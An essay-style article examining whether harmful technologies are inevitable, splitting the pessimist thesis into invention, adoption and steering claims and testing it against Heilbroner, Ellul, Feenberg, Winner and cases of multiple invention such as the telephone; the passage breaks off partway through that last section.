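# Whether the history of technology shows that harmful technologies cannot be avoided

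## What the pessimistic thesis claims

Technological pessimism is the view that human choice cannot avert harmful technologies. It holds that if a machine or method is possible and gives somebody an advantage, somebody will invent it, others will adopt it, and nobody will manage to keep its harms in check. (People also use the phrase for general gloom about modern life.) The view is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society, or both. An early and much-quoted example of determinism is Karl Marx's 1847 remark that the hand-mill produces feudal lords and the steam-mill industrial capitalists. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the pessimistic version its best-known form in the 1950s, when he argued that technique, his word for efficiency-seeking methods in every field, had escaped human direction.

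A recent statement of the underlying idea is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by three founders of a company that works on automating jobs. They argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have more or less settled which technologies will come and in what order. They compared humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", not a ship's captain who can pick a destination. On their account, people can put barriers in the stream by banning one technology or favouring another, but this only delays the water's arrival at the valley floor.

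### Three claims in one

The image of the stream runs together three claims that need different evidence. The invention claim is that somebody will work out how to make the technology. The adoption claim is that people will then use it, and widely enough to matter. The steering claim is that once the technology is in use nobody can bring its harms under control, whether by changing its form or by giving it up. (So the steering claim, despite its name, is a denial that steering works.)

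An invention can appear without anyone adopting it. The American economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, cited Hero of Alexandria, who described a working steam engine some seventeen centuries before steam drove a mill. The engine was an expensive toy, and nobody at the time could have built one that delivered useful power cheaply. Heilbroner's other example is closer to a real choice. French makers introduced interchangeable parts, which are uniform enough to fit any copy of a machine, and English makers later developed the system independently. It did not catch on in either country because governments showed little interest and the market offered little reward. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and no guild traditions hindered it.

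Adoption can likewise happen without the harms escaping control. Oil companies sold leaded petrol almost everywhere, but governments later phased it out for road vehicles. The decades of rising sales alone would confirm the invention and adoption claims but would not show whether the steering claim was true.

A pessimist needs all three claims to be true of the same technology, so an opponent needs only one to be false. Which one is false matters a good deal, because a technology that nobody ever learns how to make needs no policing, whereas if people know how to make it and choose not to, they and their successors have to keep making that choice.

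### Pessimism and determinism

Barnett and his co-authors are optimists. They expect the automation of all work to bring great material abundance and medical cures that lengthen billions of lives, and they want to speed it up. Keller, who shares their belief in technology's power over society, objected in *Water Above the Ocean* that they had argued at length that this outcome was coming but offered no evidence that it would be good. Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, makes the same distinction in the academic literature, between optimistic and critical forms of determinism.

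Determinism holds that people cannot change the course of technology, and pessimism adds that this course is harmful. Two people can therefore agree on every historical case and still disagree about whether to welcome the outcome. Fearing a technology does not make someone a pessimist in this sense. A campaigner who thinks a weapon is monstrous but expects a treaty to stop it rejects the thesis.

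Webster (2017), in *Questioning Technological Determinism through Empirical Research*, sets out the usual division between hard and soft determinism. Hard determinists think technology drives social change independently of social constraints, while soft determinists think it drives change as one influence among economic, political and cultural ones. The claim that harm is unavoidable in every case requires something close to hard determinism. Under soft determinism, the result depends on how strong the other influences are in each case. This is compatible with a weaker pessimism, which holds that people could in principle prevent the harm but usually don't.

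Webster interviewed and surveyed 31 technology directors and specialists in Virginia school districts. He found that one idea best organised their answers: people must keep up with technology or be left behind. He reads this as a form of what philosophers call the technological imperative, the assumption that whatever people can develop they should and will develop. A small qualitative study in one state cannot establish how often this belief determines whether a technology is adopted. But the finding makes universal adoption weaker evidence for determinism than it looks, because people who think a technology is inevitable may adopt it for that reason, and their adoption then seems to confirm the belief.

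### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

Heilbroner made the best-known modern argument that technology follows a fixed path, though his claim is more modest than its reputation. He argued that technologies have to arrive in a particular order, along a single main line of advance. He thought societies could not reach the steam-mill without first passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first passing through electricity.

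He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier rather than searching at random. Technology also seems to make no sudden leaps, so nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he suggested that scientists would be willing to predict the general shape of technical capability 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would make little sense if inventions came by chance.

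He thought two constraints explained this evidence. The first is knowledge, since people cannot apply what nobody yet understands. The second is what he called the material competence of an age. To build a steam engine, a society needs both an understanding of steam and workshops that can cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy; James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get the piston to fit. It also needs many other industries that can adjust to the new machine, and this requires specialised trades and a large stock of capital. On this account, Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator failed because it came too soon.

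The constraints are real, but they do not establish that technology follows a single avenue. They show that some technologies cannot come before others, not that the later technology must follow once the earlier one exists, or that nothing else could have followed instead. The evidence on leaps does not establish a single avenue either, since a path with many forks can also proceed by small steps. Some of Heilbroner's own evidence supports the other side. To show that inventions cluster, he quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Inventors all reached flight in one period, which does suggest that its time had come, but the 21 different means suggest that its form was open, and a technology's form often determines the harm it does.

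Economists still debate how open the path of technology is. Clancy, who has surveyed the evidence on path dependence (the influence of early accidents on later options), notes that the space of possible technologies seems very large, that people explore it haphazardly, and that some inventions gain an early lead by accident and then keep it. The main reply, which he also gives, is that the useful part of that space may be small, in which case inventors who started from different places would still end up with much the same tools.

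Heilbroner made a still weaker claim about how machines affect society. He argued that a given technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision, so he was confident that the computer would bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but he declined to say whether it would bring capitalists or commissars. He called his position soft determinism, a phrase he borrowed from William James. He conceded that his sequence applies only to societies that want to develop productive technology, that incentives affect the direction in which technology advances, and that a new machine must suit existing conditions. Slave labour, for instance, seems to have discouraged machinery.

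He also gave a historical reason why technology feels like an outside force. Under the market system of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, nobody in particular decided which machines would spread, and the prevailing belief in laissez-faire held back the political control that might have softened their effects. He concluded that determinism was the problem of a period in which technical change had been unleashed but the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. Heilbroner thus defends a conditional version of the invention claim and treats adoption as dependent on circumstances. He comes close to rejecting the steering claim, because he expected the problem to last only until the public gained much more control over technology than it had in 1967.

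### Bimber's three senses

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "determinism". In 1994 Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of the word, which Webster summarises.

- The *nomological* sense concerns laws. Technology advances according to the internal laws of science and engineering, each development leads inevitably to another, and social change follows whatever the social setting.
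- The *normative* sense concerns standards of judgement. When the people who make and use technology care only about function and efficiency, and stop answering to ethical or social criteria, technology comes to dominate society.
- The *unintended consequences* sense concerns foresight. Even careful and responsible people set off effects that they did not predict and cannot control.

Bimber thought that only the nomological sense deserves to be called technological determinism, because it is the only one in which technology does the determining. Heilbroner's essay is the representative example of this sense, according to a review on the blog The Frailest Thing of *Does Technology Drive History?*, the volume in which Bimber's essay appeared. Heilbroner's claim that technology advances along a single avenue fits that description well, but his soft determinism fits it rather badly. Bimber also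 argued that a theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible.

If he is right, hard determinism is difficult to defend, but pessimism can still be true, because it does not depend on laws of history. If the normative account is correct, and engineers, managers and officials consider only efficiency, harmful technologies will go ahead even though nothing compels them to. Preventing this would require changing what those people value or whom they answer to, which may be very hard but, unlike breaking a law of nature, is not impossible.

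The account from unintended consequences needs another step to support the steering claim, because failure to foresee a harm explains why people adopted a technology but not why they would keep it once the harm was plain. The historian Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum, the inertia that large technical systems acquire with age, may provide that step. The Frailest Thing reports that Hughes thought social choices best explain how young systems behave and determinism best explains how mature ones do. The steering claim could then be false of a technology in its first decade and nearly true in its fifth, by which time people have learned what the harms are.

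### What would count as evidence

Four terms describe the ways in which people might escape a harmful technology.

- *Restraint* is a decision not to develop or use a feasible technology that offers an advantage. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), sets the bar higher and requires that the decision be indefinite.
- *Delay* makes a technology come later than it otherwise would.
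- *Redirection* gives it a different form, ideally one that keeps the use and loses the harm.
- *Withdrawal* removes it after people have adopted it.

Restraint counts against the invention claim or the adoption claim, depending on when it happens. Redirection and withdrawal count against the steering claim. Delay does not strictly refute any of the three, so Barnett and colleagues can accept that it happens. They also grant that regulating a technology's use may be possible, and deny only that humanity can forgo a transformative technology altogether. This concedes more than they seem to notice, because regulating use is an ordinary way to reduce harm. It leaves them defending mostly the invention and adoption claims. Delay may matter too, if people use the extra years to develop safeguards.

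Evidence for the invention claim would be technologies that appear soon after their prerequisites do, come from several independent inventors, or emerge despite efforts to prevent them. A feasible and valuable technology that capable people left undeveloped for a long time would be evidence against it. The adoption claim is stronger if those who refuse a technology give way under competition from those who accept it, and weaker if capable states or firms do not adopt a workable and advantageous technology for generations. To test the steering claim, one would look at harms that people with the authority to act made serious efforts to reduce, and ask whether the harms fell and whether those efforts were the cause.

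Some apparent cases of restraint do not count. The electric car lost to the petrol car early in the twentieth century, but if the reason was poor batteries, that was not restraint. Barnett and colleagues raise a similar objection to nuclear power, which countries can give up fairly easily because coal, gas and hydroelricity do much the same job. They want to test the thesis on technologies that offer quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages. This is fair, since the pessimist's case is strongest there. But the test could become circular, because after any successful restraint somebody can say that the advantage cannot have been so overwhelming. To avoid this, the advantage should be judged by what informed people believed at the time.

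The thesis also needs to specify a timescale. Nobody has developed human cloning, although it seems to have been feasible for about a generation. Barnett and colleagues think this looks like a genuine counterexample, but answer that a generation is too short to tell. They may be right, but no amount of history could refute a prediction with no deadline, and for most purposes people have avoided a technology if they hold it off for a century.

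The choice of region raises a similar difficulty. The United States adopted interchangeable parts but France and England did not, so the technology would count as a failure in a history of France even though it succeeded in the world as a whole. Whether the national or global outcome matters depends on the harm. A country that bans a pollutant from its rivers gets most of the benefit whatever its neighbours do, but a country that renounces a weapon may gain nothing if its rival keeps building it.

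The thesis could mean that harmful technologies always arrive or that they usually do. One clear case of lasting restraint refutes the first claim but not the second. If people gave up one tempting technology in twenty, someone who always predicted arrival would still be right nineteen times out of twenty. Testing the weaker claim requires knowing the proportion of tempting technologies that people gave up, and therefore counting all the technologies that they could have built and had reason to want.

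Nobody seems to have such a count. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment after development, and says many need much further analysis. Even if they all held up, they would be a list of exceptions with no matching list of cases that went the other way. People who believe technology follows a fixed path have the opposite problem, because they draw their examples from technologies that exist, such as telephones and jet engines. A technology that somebody considered and dropped tends to leave few records, so the familiar examples probably make inevitability look more common than it is, though we don't know by how much.

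## Ellul's account of technique

Ellul (1954) argued in *The Technological Society* that machines were only the most visible part of a larger change, in which people had come to seek the single most efficient way of doing everything. He was a professor of law at Bordeaux, a former leader of the French Resistance and a committed Christian. The French edition attracted little attention. Aldous Huxley recommended it to a Californian research centre in 1961, and an English translation followed in 1964 with a new foreword, in which Ellul answered readers who might think him a fatalist. The main text sounds much more fatalistic than the foreword, so people who read mostly one or the other form different ideas of what he believed.

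### From methods to technique

Ellul uses "technique" to mean all the methods, in any field, that people have worked out by reasoning and that are as efficient as the current state of development allows. Economic plans, card indexes and propaganda campaigns are all examples. Besides machinery, he identifies economic technique, which ranges from the organisation of labour to national planning; the technique of organisation, which covers administration, armies and police; and human technique, which acts on people themselves and ranges from medicine to advertising.

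Ellul thought other definitions of technique were too narrow. The sociologist Marcel Mauss had tied it to traditional and mostly manual actions, which leaves out planning. The economist Jean Fourastié had tied it to growth in output, which leaves out the hydrogen bomb. Ellul's own definition avoids these gaps, but it covers activities as different as shaving and the Normandy landings and excludes very little, which makes his claims harder to test.

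Ellul calls any use of a method to get a result a technical operation, whether it is splintering a flint or programming a computer. People have always performed such operations, but the modern *technical phenomenon* appears when they add reason and consciousness to them. They use reason to compare the available methods and keep the most efficient. Because they are conscious of what this has achieved, they extend it to fields they used to leave to habit or chance. Ellul illustrates the difference with African weapons. A smith in Bechuanaland (now Botswana) who gave a sword its form without calculating anything was performing a technical operation. When the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan later used modern knowledge of weaponry to tabulate the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows, his calculation belonged to the technical phenomenon.

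Ellul's theory applies only to modern times. He thinks that up to the eighteenth century people chose between tools for many reasons, including efficiency, and that anyone who disliked the techniques of their civilisation could get away from them, as hermits did in the Roman Empire. He says explicitly that technical evolution in those centuries was not an inevitable progression. Here he differs from Heilbroner, whose fixed sequence starts with the hand-mill. Since the condition Ellul describes began only in modern times, it could presumably end.

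### Automatism

Automatism is Ellul's name for the way people come to adopt one method over another. Ellul holds that once somebody has measured the alternatives and found the most efficient one, there is nothing left to decide, just as nobody can decide whether four is greater than three. In his view, a person who picks the better method is only recording a result, which a machine could do just as well. He says the same of surgery, where nobody really chooses whether to add an operation to the repertoire once it becomes feasible.

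He then considers contests between people who use efficient methods and people who don't. Politicians who rely on flair lose to organisers trained in Lenin's methods. A country that faces enemy propaganda can answer only with propaganda of its own. In such contests, people can win only by adopting the efficient method, and they give up their freedom when they do. This is his best argument for the adoption claim, because it explains why people would take up methods they dislike. It applies only where there is a contest and the method decides who wins.

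The comparison with arithmetic is much weaker. Four is greater than three whatever the purpose, but efficiency has no meaning until somebody says what the method is for and which drawbacks count. Whether a fast car is better than a safe one, for example, depends on what the car is for. Ellul mentions industrialists who concentrated their plants as far as possible and then tried to disperse them, and others who gave up high output for steadier output. He takes these as further cases of automatism, because they had found the old method less efficient from another point of view. But they did not learn from the measurements which point of view to take.

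Ellul also knew of firms that bought patents to keep new machines out of use. He answered that capitalism could not go on resisting technique in this way and that automatism would crush it, which has not happened in the seventy years since.

### Self-augmentation

Ellul uses the term "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows from its own earlier results, without anyone deciding that it should. People in every trade look for small improvements, and these accumulate until anyone with the right training can make a large advance. Ellul points to the long series of changes to the steam engine, and to factories with suggestion boxes where workers can report flaws in their machines. He thinks individual genius matters less and less, and cites simultaneous discovery in several countries as a sign of this. He also says that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for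 a century and a half.

Ellul states two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. He compares it to counting, where one can always add 1 to the last number, and allows for reversal only when a whole society collapses. He applies the law to techniques taken together and accepts that any single technique may stall, so the disappearance of one weapon or chemical would not contradict it, and the law is no reason to think that a particular harmful technology will survive.

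Ellul's second law is that technical progress tends to be geometric, growing by multiplication rather than addition. He argues that techniques combine, so the more of them there are, the more combinations become possible. He is right that the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten techniques form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If any number can be combined, ten allow about a thousand combinations and twenty allow about a million. But most of these will be useless, and somebody has to find the good ones, so this growth does not show that useful inventions multiply at anything like the same rate.

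The problems that technique causes also lead to more technique. Ellul's example is the kitchen waste-disposal unit. It made housework easier but sent large amounts of waste into the rivers, so engineers had to find a way to put oxygen back into the water.

This bears mainly on the claim about invention. If Ellul is right, inventions will keep coming, and one inventor's refusal will rarely stop them. But he also agrees with Fourastié that nobody can know, even a short time ahead, where the next invention will appear. Self-augmentation therefore gives little reason to think that any particular technology is bound to arrive.

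### Monism

Ellul calls technique monistic because he thinks it forms a single whole, so people cannot keep the good parts and discard the bad. Of the characteristics he attributes to technique, this one matters most for the steering claim. He rejects the common view that techniques are neutral and that only their use is right or wrong. He says that a driver who kills his neighbours with a car has committed a crime, not put the car to a bad use. In his view, a technique is already a method of use, so people can either follow its rules or do without it.

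That argument is mostly about words, and his account of the police is more persuasive. A police force that wants to be sure of catching criminals needs to know about everybody, since anybody might be one. In 1951 the Paris prefect of police described files that recorded whether officers had ever suspected a person, even if no legal proceedings followed. Ellul thinks such files grow without any tyrant planning them, because each improvement helps the police do a job the public wants done.

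Ellul also gives the example of planters in Brazil who cleared forests to grow sugar cane, after which erosion carried off the topsoil. The insecticide DDT was supposed to be harmless to warm-blooded animals, but he reports that by 1951 it had proved poisonous in fatty solution and had reached calves through their mothers' milk. In his view, nobody had misapplied these techniques. He argues that people can never foresee all of a technique's effects, and that competition and cost push them to use it before they have had time to study them.

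Ellul grants that people can abandon a technique when its bad effects appear, but he denies that this solves their problem. He gives two reasons, which need different evidence. The first is that the replacement will have unforeseen effects "no less disastrous" than the old ones. Anyone can check this for a particular chemical by comparing the damage before and after it was replaced. The second is that every remedy extends organised control over people's lives. To save the soil, for instance, officials would have to move farmers off fragile land and tell the rest what to grow. This could be true even where the remedy worked. Ellul might object to a pesticide law that kept poison out of milk because it also gave administrators control over another part of life.

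One of Ellul's forecasts was specific enough to check. He thought the world could produce food for five billion people, but only "at the price of forced labor and a new kind of slavery". The world's population passed five billion in 1987 and has since passed eight billion. Modern farming has done a great deal of damage, but it has not needed a general system of forced labour.

### The linking of techniques

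Ellul next tries to show that techniques create a need for other techniques. His main example is the British textile industry. After the flying shuttle of 1733, weavers could use yarn faster than spinners could make it, which led to James Hargreaves's spinning jenny. The jenny produced more yarn than the weavers could handle, so Edmund Cartwright built his power loom. Owners then grouped their looms around a shared source of power, and the resulting factories needed capital, customers and transport. Banks, corporations and railways developed to supply them. Workers crowded into cities, which came to need town planning and mass entertainment. In the end, he says, the state had to coordinate all of this, and propaganda was needed to get people to put up with it.

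This resembles lock-in, since a technique becomes hard to remove once many others depend on it. Ellul goes further and says that nobody can change one part without changing the whole. Such dependence supports the steering claim for old and well-connected technologies. But Ellul describes every step as necessary, which his evidence does not show. A shortage of yarn explains why people wanted a spinning machine, but not why they got the one they did, and it did not determine how long factory owners could make children work at it.

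### Universalism

Ellul uses "universalism" to mean that technique spreads to every country and to every activity. He gives war and trade as the main causes of the geographical spread. Defeated peoples adopted their conquerors' machines, partly to drive the conquerors out. Trade can spread technique without any threat. When France built an oil port at Lavéra on the Mediterranean, it had to meet the international requirements for tankers of more than 30,000 tons, including the right depth of channel, special docks and reservoirs. Existing French ports had to unload these tankers using small boats, which added about three dollars to the cost of each ton of crude.

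This is evidence that the adoption claim holds for the world as a whole. A country could have refused the large tankers, but it would have kept paying the three dollars a ton. The pressure to adopt a technology depends on how serious the consequences of refusing it are, and paying three dollars a ton is much less serious than losing a war.

Ellul argues that technique had entered art, rest and even decision-making. He expects differences between countries to persist, but only because technicians will calculate that different methods suit different climates and populations. India and Greenland would then differ only on the surface. It is hard to see what difference between two countries he would have accepted as real.

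### Autonomy

Ellul's boldest claim is that technique is autonomous, meaning that it follows its own requirements and that economics, politics and morality adapt to it. His first example is the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who studied the factory as a closed organism and left aside what it made and why. Ellul adds that police forces work most efficiently when they don't have to worry about the law, and that modern people reserve moral judgment for moral questions and leave technical questions to technicians.

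Ellul exempts only the laws of physics and biology, and people work around even those. In an example from the historian Siegfried Giedion, bakers found that dough did not suit machines, so they altered the bread. Mechanised baking succeeded only after the public's taste had also changed.

If technique were autonomous in this sense, all three parts of the pessimistic thesis would follow. The steering claim would follow most directly, because no government or moral movement could change technique's course. Ellul considers the objection that states do intervene, and replies that there are only two possibilities. Either they intervene for sentimental or theoretical reasons, in which case the effect is "negative or nil", or they use political technique, in which case two techniques have combined.

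### The atomic bomb

Ellul tests several of these claims against the atomic bomb. He says that researchers in five countries had reached nearly the same point by 1939, and that war and a lack of materials elsewhere then gave the United States its lead. He denies that they could have gone straight to peaceful uses, because a bomb was the simplest application of atomic energy and generating power required solving all the problems of the bomb and more. He argues that once they had the bomb they were bound to use it, because "everything which is technique is necessarily used as soon as it is available". He calls this the principal law of the age, and quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said in 1960 that the bomb was necessary because it was possible.

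Ellul's engineering argument is doubtful. Physicists in Chicago ran a controlled reactor in December 1942, more than two years before anyone tested a bomb, and several countries have since built nuclear power stations without building weapons. His law that a technique is used as soon as it is available fits the bombings of August 1945 but not the decades since, unless keeping a weapon as a deterrent counts as using it.

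Ellul also concedes that the state's war aims were the deciding factor in atomic research, and that without them governments would not have paid for it and the whole field would have halted. He means this as support for monism, since peaceful research would have ended along with military research. But if governments could have halted the field by declining to fund it, atomic technique was not autonomous with respect to politics.

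### What the later books change

In *The Technological System*, first published in French in 1977, Ellul (1980) argued that techniques had become a system. (The English translation says "technology" for what he had called technique.) *Ellul and Technique*, an overview of his work, explains that by "system" he meant a whole in which each element has meaning only as part of that whole, a change to any element affects the whole and vice versa, and the elements are much more closely tied to one another than to anything outside.

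But Ellul now insists that no technology, however autonomous, can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context, and that a technology will fail without the right conditions. He ridicules writers who see a laboratory experiment and announce that everyone will be living that way in twenty years, and he points out that many discoveries once looked possible and never materialised. This is far weaker than the law that people use every technique as soon as it is available, and it leaves that law true of only some technologies.

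He also argued that the technological system lacks feedback, the kind of correction a thermostat makes when it measures the error and adjusts the furnace. When a technique does damage, he thought, people add another technique to compensate instead of changing the first one at the source, as they did with the polluted rivers. This makes the steering claim more precise, because it attributes the failure to a missing mechanism, which one can look for. Courts, insurers and safety regulators do seem to send information about harm back to the people who cause it, though often late.

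In 1954 Ellul expected electronic brains to reach an intellectual power beyond human capability, but by the time of the later book he dismissed talk of machines that live and think as "infantile anthropocentrism". He was more interested in how computers coordinate activities. He describes how factories once kept separate workshops with their own stocks, so that a breakdown in one did not spread. A continuous line of very large machines replaced these workshops, and it could not function without automated information. He thought computers did something similar for society, by letting previously separate techniques such as banking, transport and administration work as one system.

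*The Technological Bluff*, published in French in 1988, was Ellul's last major book on technique. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, treat the bluff as one of his three main theses, along with autonomy and determinism. The bluff is talk that presents each new technique as the answer to society's problems without mentioning its drawbacks. Ellul countered that technique is ambivalent, meaning that every technical advance involves some loss, creates more and harder problems than it solves, does harm that nobody can separate from its benefits, and has effects that nobody foresaw. Most of this was already in the 1954 book, but he now gave unpredictability more weight. Unpredictability weakens the case for pessimism, because if nobody can foresee the effects of a technique, Ellul could not know that they would be bad on balance.

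In the early 1980s, Ellul had hoped that small computers might help people build a more decentralised society. By the time he wrote *The Technological Bluff*, he believed the chance had gone. So even on his own account, people could for a time have taken a different course.

### The 1964 foreword

In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul denied that he was a pessimist and asked readers who thought so to show which of his facts were wrong. He said he was describing large groups and long trends. He did not deny that individuals act freely, but held that their actions are not visible at that level and, at the time, did not influence social or economic mechanisms.

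He put the point about fatalism as a conditional. If people give up their responsibility for values and aim only to adapt and succeed, things will happen as he describes. He claimed to offer the most probable development, which events might prove false, and he named three events that could do so:

- a general war so destructive that no technological society survived it;
- an increasing number of people becoming fully aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives, and deciding to assert their freedom by upsetting the course of events;
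- an intervention by God.

Ellul compared himself to a doctor who gives a prognosis while knowing that the patient may recover unexpectedly or die of something else. He offered no cure because he saw not even the beginning of one in existing facts. But he thought that seeing what determines one's life is the first act of freedom, and he wanted the book to wake people up. If enough readers had responded, they would have helped prove his forecast wrong.

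The foreword therefore supports only the weaker pessimism, that people could prevent the harm but probably won't. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, where Ellul writes that "no power on earth can withstand" the pressures of technique and that it is too late to set limits to it. His translator, John Wilkinson, agreed with the foreword. He denied that Ellul was a technological determinist and reported Ellul's view that there were other ways out but nobody wanted them. Hanks and Hanks, however, count determinism among Ellul's theses. The most charitable reading is that the main text describes what happens while nobody resists. Ellul later made resistance look harder when he criticised the American writer Charles Reich for supposing that a change of consciousness would be enough to bring technology under control.

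### Who acts?

In the main text, Ellul describes technique as choosing, eliminating, demanding and refusing. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote another foreword to the 1964 edition, took Ellul's essential point to be that this happens without a plan and without anyone willing it. Wilkinson admitted that the book describes the growth of technique without offering causal mechanisms. He defended this by comparison with modern physics, where researchers often make do with equations that predict without a mechanism.

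Ellul's own defence was that society is more than the sum of what individuals do. This has some merit, since nobody decides to have a traffic jam, and a list of each driver's intentions would describe one poorly. But traffic engineers can still explain the jam by what drivers do and say what would clear it.

Parts of his book allow an explanation of this kind. Specialists recommend the method with the best figures, and officials and managers accept it because they have to show results. Rivals who decline it fall behind. The public admires technical progress and seldom objects. Put this way, the theory is close to Bimber's normative sense of determinism, in which the people who make and use technology judge it only by its efficiency. This version is quite plausible but much weaker than the original, since one would expect exceptions wherever competition is mild, the decision-makers care about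 something else, or the public holds them responsible for the damage.

### Can anything refute it?

If a government bans a pesticide and fewer people fall ill, Ellul can say that the ban is itself an administrative technique, so technique has grown. If the ban fails, he can say that moral objections never work against technique. He allowed only these two possibilities for state action, and they cover every outcome, so no regulation, however successful, could count against his claim that technique is autonomous.

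The three events in Ellul's foreword do little to test his account. A war that destroyed industrial society would end the trend without showing that he had misjudged it, and he placed divine intervention outside sociology. A mass awakening is a better test, but he does not say how many people it would take or what they would have to change.

Ellul could defend his account as a diagnosis of a civilisation, to be judged by how much it explains, but a useful diagnosis also rules some things out. Several of his narrower claims can be tested in this way. He claims that people use a technique as soon as they have it, which is false if capable states leave a useful weapon unbuilt for decades. He claims that replacements prove as disastrous as what they replace, which is false if a ban removes a pollutant and the substitute does much less damage. He also claims that states achieve nothing when they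 act against technical considerations, which is false if ministers imposed such a ban for moral reasons. His forecasts about food and capitalism were also testable, and they have not come true.

Merton thought the book less penetrating than *The Engineers and the Price System* by the economist Thorstein Veblen, and said that Ellul used historical evidence more sparingly and with less assurance than the historian Lewis Mumford did. Merton recommended Ellul's system "with some critical modification" and invited readers to look for the flaws in its gloomy forecasts. His complaint about evidence is fair, because Ellul mostly gives examples that fit his account and doesn't try to count the techniques that people considered and rejected.

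### Feenberg and Winner

In *Questioning Technology* (1999), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg accused Ellul and Martin Heidegger of essentialism, meaning that they reduced technology to efficiency and control and treated the differences between designs as unimportant. Feenberg argued that several designs will usually work, and that efficiency alone does not select one. People with different interests struggle over the design, and the one that wins later looks like the only sensible choice. He used the example of American steamboats, whose boilers exploded and killed passengers for decades while owners resisted the cost of making them safer. Congress imposed safety rules in 1852. Political decisions changed what counted as a good boiler, and engineers today would call one that bursts easily defective rather than cheap and efficient.

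Ellul did not think technique was timeless, since he dated its modern form to the eighteenth century, and he agreed that methods vary from place to place. He could also reply that boiler inspection is a technique, and that Americans went on seeking efficiency after 1852 as they had before. All of that may be true, but the steering claim is about whether people can control the harm a technology does, and for that the design of the boiler matters more than the general outlook of the age.

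The political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul more seriously than most of Ellul's critics did, and tried to keep what was right in Ellul's account without treating technique as an agent. One of the main ideas in Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, an organisation builds a large system for some purpose and later looks for purposes that will keep it in use. The organisation may cultivate demand for its product or gain influence over the officials who regulate it. The bakers who changed the public's taste in bread are a small example.

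His other idea is *drift*. People develop many technologies, each for its own limited purpose, and these interact in ways nobody foresaw. The result is a society that nobody chose. On this account, nobody ever controlled the whole, so people have not lost control to technology.

Reverse adaptation and drift are easier to test than autonomy. Reverse adaptation involves particular organisations, so researchers can examine their budgets and lobbying, and it can be strong in one industry and absent from another. It supports the steering claim best where a powerful industry already backs a technology. Drift explains why people fail to foresee harms, but not why they would tolerate them once they noticed them.

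Ellul would probably object that any way of correcting drift requires experts, forecasts and new agencies, all of which are technique. He would be right, and the objection is serious if the growth of technique is itself the harm. By that standard, people who get clean rivers along with a larger inspectorate have lost some of their freedom. But they still have clean rivers, which would have been impossible if the steering claim were true.

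## Inventions made independently more than once

If the invention claim is true, it should not matter much who the inventors are, because somebody else would have done the same work a little later. The usual evidence for this is multiple invention, in which two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time. Heilbroner, Ellul, and Barnett and colleagues all appeal to it.

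### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions, from sunspots to the steamboat, that two or more people had apparently made independently. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know it in advance. One example was the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. They asked whether it was not inevitable, given railways and electric motors. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), who quotes this passage in *What Technology Wants*, thought such cases suggest that if history ran again, very similar inventions would appear in a very similar order.

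The list supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Well over half of its entries are discoveries in science or mathematics, where there was often only one thing to find. The two astronomers who calculated the position of Neptune were looking for the same planet, whereas people trying to fly had, by Gilfillan's count, 21 different means of doing it. Describing an invention broadly also makes it seem to have more inventors. Ogburn and Thomas gave "flying machine" a single entry and named the Wright brothers, Samuel Langley and others as claimants. But Langley's full-sized aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew, and the Wrights' main advance was a way of controlling the aircraft in the air.

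Robert Merton, who also wrote a foreword to Ellul's book, collected more than 260 cases of independent discovery, or "multiples". He argued that multiples are the normal case and that discoveries made by one person are the ones that need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke thinks one of Merton's more plausible reasons was that scientists worry about priority, which makes sense only if they expect somebody else to make the same discovery. On this view, most single discoveries would have been multiples if the first person to publish had not given everyone else a reason to stop. That must be true of many discoveries, but it is hard to test as a general rule without finding the rivals' notebooks, because any discovery made by one person can be counted as a multiple cut short.

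Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when social needs or developments within the science have turned the attention of enough investigators to the problem. People who cite multiple discoveries as proof of inevitability tend to forget the second condition. Merton also stressed that scientists who work far apart are responding to much the same social and intellectual forces. For example, Kelly notes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace independently arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus.

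### The telephone, aluminium and the jet engine

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's patent application for the telephone reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray filed notice of a similar device. Neither man had yet transmitted intelligible speech. The engineering writer Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, was unsure whether Gray's telephone counted as a serious development effort or only a description. Both men had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted to do, and this helps explain the timing. If Bell had given up in 1875, somebody would probably have built a telephone within a few years, though perhaps not Gray, who at first saw more money in the telegraph.

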